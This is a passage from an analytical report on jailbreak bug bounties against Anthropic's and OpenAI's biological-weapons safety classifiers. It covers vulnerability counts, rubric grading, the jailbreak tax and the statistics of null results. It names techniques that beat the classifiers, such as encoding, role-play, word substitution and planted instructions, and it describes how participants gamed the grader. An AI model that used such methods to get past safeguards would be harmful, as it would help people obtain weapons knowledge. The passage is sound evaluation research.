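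The most successful methods included encoding text, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and planting instructions in text the model reads. Encoding and word substitution exploit a weakness of checking inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, which Anthropic later addressed with the exchange classifier.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader gave participants immediate feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was correct. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real deployment it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found. Both points are fair, although a real attacker would also have had more than a week.

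The challenge involved fewer estimated hours than the first programme and had the opposite result. The prototype may have survived the first programme partly because it refused so much, but the subject, the questions, the feedback and the number of attackers also changed between the two. Anthropic's account of the challenge gives no refusal rate for the classifiers used, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference in results came from loosening them.

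### The 2025 bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In May 2025, Anthropic asked participants from its earlier programme and new applicants to attack an updated set of classifiers before release. The classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). The programme was invitation-only and closed on 18 May.

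Anthropic was preparing stricter measures against misuse and model theft, which it calls ASL-3 protections, and the bounty was in effect a rehearsal for them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not require these protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but the company expected that a later model might. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, with the protections in place, and on 22 May it moved the bounty's participants to testing the classifiers on Opus 4.

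Anthropic updated its bounty announcement after the bounty closed, but the update doesn't mention what anyone found. The results are probably in a January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Like the bounty, the paper's tests of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the guarded model. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions at that level, and participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours of work.

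The paper doesn't name the programme, so the match is inferred from the guarded model and the design, and the figures may also include other testing of the same system. If the match is correct, the classifiers did considerably worse in the May bounty than in either earlier campaign.

When Anthropic introduced the redesigned classifiers to general readers, it wrote that people had found one universal jailbreak in a bounty on the first generation, presumably the February challenge. The technical paper may complicate that summary. It describes four more attacks on the same general design that got answers to every question, although at half detail, a lower bar than some of Anthropic's definitions of a universal jailbreak.

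### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues provide the only published comparison of bounty results across several classifiers. They divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because participants put different amounts of work into each system. They count only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who might be using their free access for ordinary work.

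| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities and queries | Per 1,000 queries | Reported time to find | Refusal rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered everything | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours, for the one that answered everything | 0.038% | 150 |
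| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants needed about 53,000 queries per vulnerability against the older design, and about 113,000 against both the exchange classifier and the first cascade. They found one vulnerability in the final system, after 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. The attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, but not to all of them.

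This comparison fixes the main problem with the first programme. All four refusal rates are below 0.1%, measured on production traffic (for the final system, in a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic). Participants were therefore attacking systems that a company could plausibly run, and the results can't be explained by a classifier that refuses almost everything.

The comparison between the systems is less reliable. The cleanest pair is the exchange classifier and the older design, which faced the same eight questions under the same rules but guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference affected the result much, because the earlier paper had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The replayed queries from the first programme support this view, since trained refusals barely reduced the success rate and classifiers reduced it a lot.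 But a more capable model may be better at following complicated disguised instructions, which the earlier tests did not examine.

Before testing the first cascade, Anthropic changed much more, and it kept the changes for the final system:

- It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, together with their grading rubrics.
- It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a 5% bonus for each additional answer that reached at least three-quarters of an unguarded model's detail.
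- It paid more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions.
- It replaced prepaid credits with free access to the guarded model.

Some of these changes should have made attackers more effective, and others could have lowered the rate for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. Practice questions with rubrics helped people prepare better submissions. Free access encourages people to send more queries, including careless or automated ones, and each extra query lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query. Lower rewards for partial attacks may have led some participants not to report an attack that got six questions answered. Participants also gained experience in earlier rounds, which would have helped them attack the later systems. It is hard to say whether these effects together raised or lowered the rate.

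The numbers in the bottom three rows are also very small. One more successful attack would have doubled the final system's rate, making it equal to the rates for the exchange classifier and the first cascade. The older design looks weaker than its successors, but there is too little data to rank the three newer systems reliably.

The discovery times also need careful interpretation. They are participants' own estimates, and the paper reports the final system's 30 hours as the longest minimum time for any of the four. Only one vulnerability was found in that system, so the minimum is the time that one took. Against the exchange classifier, the attack that got everything answered took 100 hours, but the other vulnerability must have taken no more than 30, or that classifier's minimum would have been longer than the final system's. A campaign that finds more vulnerabilities has more chances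 to find a quick one, so the minimum tends to fall as the count rises.

The definition of a universal jailbreak also varies within the paper. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack answered all eight questions at half detail. For the first cascade, they claim only that none answered all eight at a level similar to an unguarded model's. They also disclose that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

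Anthropic now runs its standing biology programme instead of separate rounds, although it occasionally adds targeted rounds for classifiers it hopes to launch. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, which the earlier bounties did not measure. Anthropic's help page for the programme lists the rules and rewards but not the number of successful reports.

### OpenAI's programmes

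OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 and has kept much the same format since. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Applicants submitted their track record and a 150-word plan. Two months later, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) invited attacks on GPT-5.

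| Model | Testing began | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

Bounty testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, according to Cyber Security News' *GPT‑5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Strengthen Advanced AI Capabilities* and OpenAI's own notice. That round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI made the programme ongoing that July, starting with GPT-5.6 and keeping GPT-5.5 in scope until its original end date.

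OpenAI requires a single prompt that works from a fresh chat, which is narrower than Anthropic's requirement. Since the GPT-5 round, the prompt must also avoid triggering moderation. An attack that builds up over a long conversation, or a method adapted to each question, might not qualify, although either could give a real attacker the same answers. In the two 2025 rounds, OpenAI partly allowed for this by offering $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped that prize and offers only smaller, discretionary awards for partial wins.

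So if nobody claimed the top reward in one of these rounds, that would rule out less than the same result in one of Anthropic's rounds. The moderation rule makes the test harder for attackers, but it is realistic, because triggering moderation in ordinary use could alert the company to what someone is doing.

The original offers also paid the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. Anyone who suspected somebody else was ahead had less reason to keep going, and a second, different jailbreak might have earned nothing. Anthropic's standing programme pays for each new universal jailbreak, so people have a reason to continue after the first success.

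OpenAI also opened a Safety Bug Bounty in 2026 for other ways its products could cause harm. It excludes jailbreaks, so it provides no evidence about biology classifiers. Someone who finds a jailbreak has to apply to the private programme instead.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the outcome of any of these rounds. Its announcements don't include how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anybody won. OpenAI may have raised the reward in 2026 because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had succeeded and it wanted more reports like that one.

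OpenAI has been more open about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It said the institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, while testing the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute specially configured systems to attack, strengthened its safeguards in response to the findings, and let the institute test again. The private bounties may have produced similar findings, but no comparable count is public.

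### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Participants in Anthropic's standing programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, the details of the classifiers, who else took part, or any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

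There are good reasons to keep some of these details private. A jailbreak is dangerous while it works, and one that Anthropic has fixed may still work on another company's model. If the questions became public, a developer could no longer be sure that later attackers hadn't prepared for them, and a classifier could be well trained on those questions but weak on others.

But the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking several things that affect the results. They can't tell whether someone making a weapon would need answers to the questions, even though success in the first programme varied about eightfold between questions. They also can't review how a company classified a disputed submission. The February challenge had a borderline universal jailbreak, and the first programme had an apparent one that Anthropic attributed to a deployment error. In both cases, readers have only the company's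 description. Outsiders also can't confirm that a developer has fixed a reported hole, because the person who found it isn't free to show whether the attack still works.

A company can also make its classifiers look stronger than they are by publishing only the bounties that went well, and participants in the others can't correct the record. There is some evidence that Anthropic does not do this systematically. It announced within days that people had beaten its February demo, and the 2026 paper includes the older design's 13 vulnerabilities and the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the first cascade. But Anthropic chose when to report the 13 vulnerabilities, and if they came from the bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the public waited about eight months to learn about them.

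Developers could publish much of this without helping attackers. Nobody could learn how an attack worked from the number of participants, queries, hours and successful reports, the target system's refusal rate, or the rules for counting a success. Anthropic has published most of these figures for the final system in the table above. OpenAI could do the same for its four rounds without releasing any prompts.

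## How a jailbreak is scored

Every bounty result depends on judging whether an answer reveals enough to count as a jailbreak. Participants submit long technical answers that few people are qualified to judge, so Anthropic leaves most of this judgement to language models. In the first programme, HackerOne's staff had Claude grade the submissions by rubric grading, which scores an answer by how many expected points it contains.

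### From an unguarded answer to a pass mark

To build a rubric, Sharma and colleagues have a helpful-only model answer the forbidden question five times. Another model picks out the key phrases in each answer and groups them into topics, usually 8 to 18. It then merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping the phrases that the answers share.

Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the rubric has 12 topics. The five unguarded answers cover 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7 topics, an average of 8. (Real unguarded answers also tend to cover about two-thirds of their rubric.) The pass mark in the bounty was half the average, rounded up, which here is 4 topics. So an answer can pass as having "half the detail of an unguarded model" by covering a third of the rubric.

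A grader model then compares each submitted answer with the rubric. The answer earns one point for a topic if it contains at least one of that topic's phrases. "Strong white flour" would earn the flour point, and adding "12% protein" would earn nothing more. Words from the question don't count, so repeating "sourdough" earns nothing. If a participant got the model to write in code, the graders work from a plain-English version.

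Here is how two invented answers might score:

| Rubric topic | General bread guide | Guide to sourdough starters |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding the starter | – | 1 |
| Checking that the starter is ready | – | 1 |
| Type of flour | 1 | – |
| Proportion of water | – | – |
| Amount of salt | 1 | – |
| Rest before kneading | – | – |
| Folding schedule | – | – |
| Length of the first rise | – | 1 |
| Shaping | 1 | – |
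| Overnight chill | – | – |
| Oven temperature | 1 | – |
| Steam in the oven | – | – |
| **Total (pass mark 4)** | **4** | **3** |

The grader passes the general guide, which uses packaged yeast and so can't teach anyone to make sourdough, but fails the starter guide, which may be all an experienced baker needs. A grader can make both mistakes with weapons questions too, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had trouble separating harmless knowledge from usable instructions.

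The rubric also measures similarity to the unguarded model's answers, which may be wrong. If that model makes the same mistake in all five answers, repeating the mistake can earn a point, while a correct method the model never mentioned earns nothing. Half the detail of a more capable model's answer may also be more dangerous than half the detail of a weaker model's, so the same pass mark can mean different amounts of help.

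### How participants exploited the grader

A participant could get the general bread guide by asking about "a white loaf" instead of sourdough. Similarly, the softened questions in the first programme drew out general techniques that happened to match the rubric. When Sharma and colleagues read high-scoring reports themselves, they found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them.

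That makes the classifiers look better than the raw scores do, but the judgement comes from the company that built them, and the paper prints only two of the submissions. The judgement also weakens the evidence from the hours of red-teaming, because Anthropic paid participants for rubric points, which gave them good reason to spend time fooling the grader. Someone who wanted a working weapon would have spent that time looking for useful answers.

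The pass mark also affected the stricter results. Anthropic paid participants in full for a question once their answer reached half the unguarded model's detail, so they had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues concede that people might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive. This weakens the finding that no report matched the unguarded model on more than five questions. A later bonus for answers with three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail partly fixed the problem.

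For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues added a check in which another model decides whether the text answers the original question. They also lowered the rubric requirement to a quarter of the usual score, with a minimum of two topics. The bounty did not include the extra check, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those from the automated tests.

Softening a question can make it much less likely to work, even on a model with no safeguards. Only about 16% of the replayed bounty queries worked on such a model, so most would have failed whatever the classifiers did. With both classifiers, the success rate was 0.5%. The safeguards therefore stopped about 31 in every 32 queries that would otherwise have worked, rather than 199 in every 200 attempts.

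### What half an answer is worth

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect rubric scores to real harm. In the model, a person must succeed at every step of a process with many steps. They assume the person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time with less than half.

Their most successful participant matched the unguarded model on six of ten questions. They generously assume half detail on the rest, which gives an average chance per step of

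$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

The chance of finishing ten steps is about 7%, compared with 60% with an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, the reduction is roughly 100,000-fold, according to the paper.

The researchers present this model as an illustration, and its three percentages are assumptions. The result depends heavily on how useful a half-detailed answer is. In the model, someone who got half-detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process would finish about once in 1,000 attempts, even though the bounty would have counted the same attack as a complete success. If half-detailed answers were nearly as useful as full ones, most of the calculated protection would disappear.

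### Which questions, and how many

Only four reports in the first programme included an answer to the hardest question, so at most four could have met the requirement to answer all ten. A developer could make a classifier look robust by including one question that almost nobody can get answered. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see the questions.

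Developers also disagree about how many answers make a jailbreak universal. Anthropic's first programme required ten, and so did OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Some of the other definitions have no number at all:

| Where the definition appears | What the attack must do |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, general definition | Reliably get detailed answers to the "vast majority" of questions in a domain |
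| Anthropic's first programme | Answer all ten questions at half detail |
| Cunningham and colleagues, tests of the final system | Answer all eight questions at half detail |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Answer all ten questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The same, with five questions |
| OpenAI, ongoing programme | Defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge" of unstated length |
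| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet bounty | Consistently bypass safeguards "across many topics" |
| Anthropic, standing biology programme | Work "across a wide range of prompts and scenarios" |

Small changes in wording can greatly change how many jailbreaks count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues say the earlier paper's definition requires answers to "a majority" of questions, but that paper says "vast majority". If a majority were enough, all 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in their paper would be broad enough to count as universal, because each got answers to at least six of the eight questions. Requiring answers to all eight at half detail leaves five, plus any against the first cascade, for which they give no figure.

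Two hypothetical attacks target the same eight questions. The broad attack gets the model to answer all eight with 60% of the unguarded model's detail, but the attacker has to adjust the prompt for each question. The deep attack uses a single prompt and gets the model to answer six in full detail.

| Rule | Broad attack | Deep attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than five of eight at half detail (high-risk vulnerability) | Passes | Passes |
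| More than three-quarters of requests (FAR.AI's measure of breadth) | Passes | Fails, at exactly three-quarters |
| All eight at half detail | Passes | Fails |
| All eight in as much detail as an unguarded model | Fails | Fails |
| One prompt that answers everything | Fails | Fails |

The broad attack is closer to universal, but the deep attack may be more dangerous. Suppose each question corresponds to one step of a process, with the success rates that Sharma and colleagues assume. An attacker who depends on the model for all eight steps has about a 0.4% chance of finishing with the broad attack and a 0.2% chance with the deep one. If the attacker already knows how to do the two steps that the deep attack misses, those chances rise to about 2% and 74%.

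For cyberattacks, Anthropic's draft severity scale grades a jailbreak's breadth by degree. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but graders still have to decide what counts as a separate task.

The draft also compares a jailbreak's output with what attackers can already get elsewhere, whereas the biology rubrics compare it with the output of an unguarded version of the same model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The biology rubrics don't account for what is already public, so an answer copied from a public textbook could earn full marks if the unguarded model gives the same information.

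### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. The model may have to decode a disguised request, play a role or write in an unusual format while it works on the problem, which can cause mistakes. Researchers call the loss in performance a jailbreak tax.

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on weapons questions because few people can check the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained some models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, and for another model they reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs. To check that the odd wording wasn't causing mistakes, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and other harmless subjects, and kept only those the model could still solve in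 that form.

They then applied eight kinds of attack and counted correct answers among the questions that the model no longer refused:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If a model normally gets 80% right and a jailbroken version gets 50% right, the jailbreak tax is 37.5%, the proportion of the model's accuracy that was lost. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced it by 92% in mathematics. Attacks that rewrote the request tended to reduce accuracy the most. Attacks with similar success at getting past refusals could have very different taxes, so the number of refusals overcome is a poor guide to how good the answers are.

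Cunningham and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly below the model's score under the more damaging attack. A novice relying on those answers would often be misled. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the difference between the attacks suggests people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

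Later results support the warning. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using biology and general science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including bounty participants. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average jailbreak tax, or loss in performance, was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. The stronger models could decode disguised requests that the weaker ones could not.

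The tax also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task instead of answering questions, several of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance on long, complicated projects more than the multiple-choice averages suggest.

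An average over 28 jailbreaks consists mostly of attacks that Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked almost every time. Some elaborate codes got through more often, but they reduced the models' performance by about a third. This loss isn't a reliable extra layer of protection, because not every successful attack causes such a large one. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifier and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, probably because it left the question itself unchanged.

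Bounty results already reflect some of the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken. Rubric grading compares a jailbroken answer with one from an unguarded model, so an attack that makes the model leave things out gets a lower score. A developer who counts successful jailbreaks and then subtracts something for lost capability may be counting the same loss twice. The grading can miss factual errors, however, because a muddled answer can still contain enough of the right phrases to pass.

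Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will meaningfully reduce a model's capability when making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence supports this advice, because attackers can choose their attack and need only one that works with little loss of capability.

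## What a failed search for jailbreaks can certify

When a bounty ends without a winner, the developer knows that no participant submitted a universal jailbreak that passed the grading. A safety case needs the stronger claim that the people the developer wants to stop will not get one either. To make that claim, the developer must assume that nobody found a jailbreak and withheld it, that a jailbreak these participants missed would be hard for other people to find, and that the result carries over to questions outside the bounty and to the version of the system the public uses.

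A participant might keep a jailbreak secret to sell it or use it later, but this would be fairly difficult because the developer logs every query and would probably notice a complete attack. The other assumptions are much less reliable.

### Zero successes in 113 reports

In Anthropic's first programme, none of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered at half detail. The underlying success rate could still be above zero, because a low rate often produces no successes in a short run. Suppose every report has the same chance *p* of containing a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that *n* reports contain none is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing nothing is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

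$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 113 reports, the limit is 2.7%, or about one report in 38. Sharma and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their count. If the true rate were that high, a second programme of the same size would have about a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

The limit also depends on what counts as a trial, and there are several reasonable choices:

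| One trial | Trials without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any report | 113 | 2.7% |
| A report that Anthropic did not discard | 85 | 3.5% |
| An active participant | 183 | 1.6% |
| 100 hours of work | 47 | 6.4% |

The last row counts every 100 hours of work as one trial, because that is how long it took to develop the only attack in a later campaign that got every question past the exchange classifier. If a universal jailbreak takes that long to develop, someone who gives up after an afternoon has barely tested for one. The 183 active participants worked about 26 hours each on average, and many probably did far less. Participants spent 1,736 hours on the 198,000 queries against Anthropic's final system in 2026, which amounts to only 17 trials. None of those trials got all eight questions answered at half detail, which gives an upper limit of 18% on the chance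 that a trial succeeds.

### Why attackers are not independent draws

The rule of three suits a factory that tests light bulbs picked at random from a production line, because each test adds information about the line and a bulb that works doesn't affect the next one. Attackers' attempts differ from these tests in several ways that affect the result.

Red-teamers learn as they go, so their chance of success can rise during a campaign. In the February 2025 challenge, all four winners succeeded in the last two days. Applying the rule of three on the fifth evening would have given a misleadingly low upper limit on the chance of success.

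Participants also tend to try similar things, because people who break language models read the same papers and start from the same published jailbreaks. Some participants in the first programme also used other language models to help develop their attacks. Sharma and colleagues list a wide range of techniques from that programme, including role-play, encodings, requests placed inside images, and conversations that escalated gradually, but many of the attempts may still have missed the same weaknesses.

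Suppose a universal jailbreak exists, and there is a 50% chance that it is the kind of method this community would think of. If it is, each report has a 5% chance of containing it; otherwise, no report will. A programme with 113 reports then has a 49.8% chance of finding the jailbreak, and one with 226 reports has a 50.0% chance. Doubling the number of reports barely raises the chance of success, but recruiting people who think differently might raise it a lot.

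Attackers also choose which weaknesses to target. In the first programme, the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so fewer than 113 reports seriously tested the classifiers. The choice of attacks matters even more when they are fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although near-zero attack success had originally been reported for most of the 12.

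### Margins of error on the 2026 counts

The comparison of four classifier systems by Cunningham and colleagues found some high-risk vulnerabilities, so it is more informative than a campaign that found none, but the counts are small. The intervals below are not from the paper but were calculated from its counts, assuming that high-risk vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). Under that assumption, an interval calculated this way contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

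| System | Vulnerabilities and queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The one for the final system stretches from almost nothing to a rate higher than the older design's measured rate.

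Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. People found 14 vulnerabilities across the older design and the final system, only one of them in the final system, which received 22% of the queries. If the two were equally easy to break, the final system would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they claim a difference. With three times as many queries to the final system and the same success rate, it would have been about 2%, so a longer campaign could have settled the matter.

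The evidence looks better if the three newer systems are grouped together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This fits the view that checking the answer together with the request made the classifiers stronger, but the support is weak because someone who picks a grouping after seeing the data can often find a favourable one.

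All of these figures probably understate the uncertainty, because a query is usually one step in a longer search and one good idea can produce several reports. If a few skilled people found most of the 13 vulnerabilities, the effective sample size is closer to the number of those people than to 695,000 queries, and the intervals should be wider. The rules, questions and guarded models also changed between campaigns, which adds uncertainty that intervals of this kind don't capture.

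### How far a null result should move a prior belief

The calculations so far concern the rate at which people succeed. A developer may also want to know whether a universal jailbreak exists at all. Let *q* be the probability that one exists, as judged before the campaign, and let *d* be the chance that the campaign finds one if it exists. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that one exists after the campaign has found nothing:

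$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

Suppose the developer starts out 95% sure that a universal jailbreak exists, and that a two-month campaign with a large prize pot would find it half the time if it does. If the campaign finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls only to 0.475/0.525, or about 90%.

| Probability before the campaign | Campaign finds half | Campaign finds 90% | Campaign finds 99% |
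|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |

A starting probability of 95% seems too high. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible, and Sharma and colleagues expect continued testing to reveal new weaknesses. Anthropic has published results of human attacks on six classifier systems, counting the prototype and the one in the February challenge, and people found a universal jailbreak in four of them, though the definition of "universal jailbreak" varied. Even a developer who starts at 50% needs a reason to think the new system is unusually good.

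The chance of detection is harder to estimate, but some evidence suggests it is well below 99%. The first cascade is the only case where someone checked a bounty's null result and published the outcome. In that case, outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty had missed.

A developer could measure detection more directly by leaving a known weakness in a test system and counting how many participants find it. The deployment error in the first programme, described earlier, was an accidental version of this experiment. Only one report used the error to reach what looked like a universal jailbreak. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the error was present, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate from it, but a deliberate version would take few resources to run.

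Repeating the campaign helps only if each round has a new chance of finding a jailbreak. Suppose we are 95% confident that a jailbreak exists, and each round has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Five failed rounds would lower that confidence to 37%. If the same people try the same methods five times, it should fall only to about 90%.

#### Failure-free hours

A related result comes from research on safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe about a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* is

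$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

By this formula, a classifier that has withstood 4,720 hours of attacks has an even chance of withstanding another 4,720 hours of similar attacks. The February challenge involved about 3,700 hours, so the chance of a break would have been 44% even if Anthropic had used the same classifiers in both campaigns. The different results are therefore much less surprising than they look, although the systems did differ.

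An observer with prior evidence of a program's reliability can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test. In a simple version of the model, good prior evidence counts as extra hours of failure-free running before the test begins. If the observer can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the program will run another million without failing, the prior evidence must be worth 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini use the same numbers to show that the observer must believe the conclusion almost completely before running the test.

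They also considered whether a good development method could supply that confidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, its expected chance of succeeding next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successes out of three give 80%. Constitutional Classifiers don't have an unbroken record, so the method's history supports less confidence than that.

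### What software testing cannot establish

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument before language models existed. He wrote in *Structured programming* that programs have far too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling them, so testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, adds an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, since a programmer can try them all. Nobody can try every prompt, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

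Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should be based on the program's text. A safety classifier can't be proved correct this way today, because its behaviour comes from learned parameters and nobody has formally defined what makes an answer harmful.

Engineers can test bridges and other physical structures despite the endless conditions they may face, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this kind of continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs, and there is usually no equivalent of a heavier load that covers all the lighter ones. Classifiers are probably somewhat smoother than ordinary programs, since two paraphrases of a request often get similar scores, but an attacker looks for the cases where the scores differ.

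#### Accidents and attacks

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing a very strict standard would require. Its example is flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take about 114 years.

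No developer claims that level of reliability for a safety classifier, so the million-year figure does not apply. But classifiers also face deliberate attacks. Flight software gets its inputs from sensors and pilots, who are not trying to make it fail, so a very rare bug does little damage. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An attacker who finds a fault like that in a classifier can trigger it repeatedly and tell others how. The frequency of a fault in random use is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find on purpose, which is what matters to an attacker.

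According to the same literature, test inputs must resemble the inputs the system will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's measured reliability applies only to the environment where it was measured, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another. In a bounty, the inputs come from people who applied, passed a screening that covered their ethics, and worked on a list of questions for a prize. Someone who wants a weapon may have more or less scientific knowledge and patience than they do.

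#### Fixing what the test finds

After developers repair the weaknesses that a campaign uncovers, they may want to count the whole test history as evidence for the repaired classifier. Software engineers tried to formalise this kind of inference with reliability growth models, which predict how dependable a program will be after each repair. One set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed shows diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

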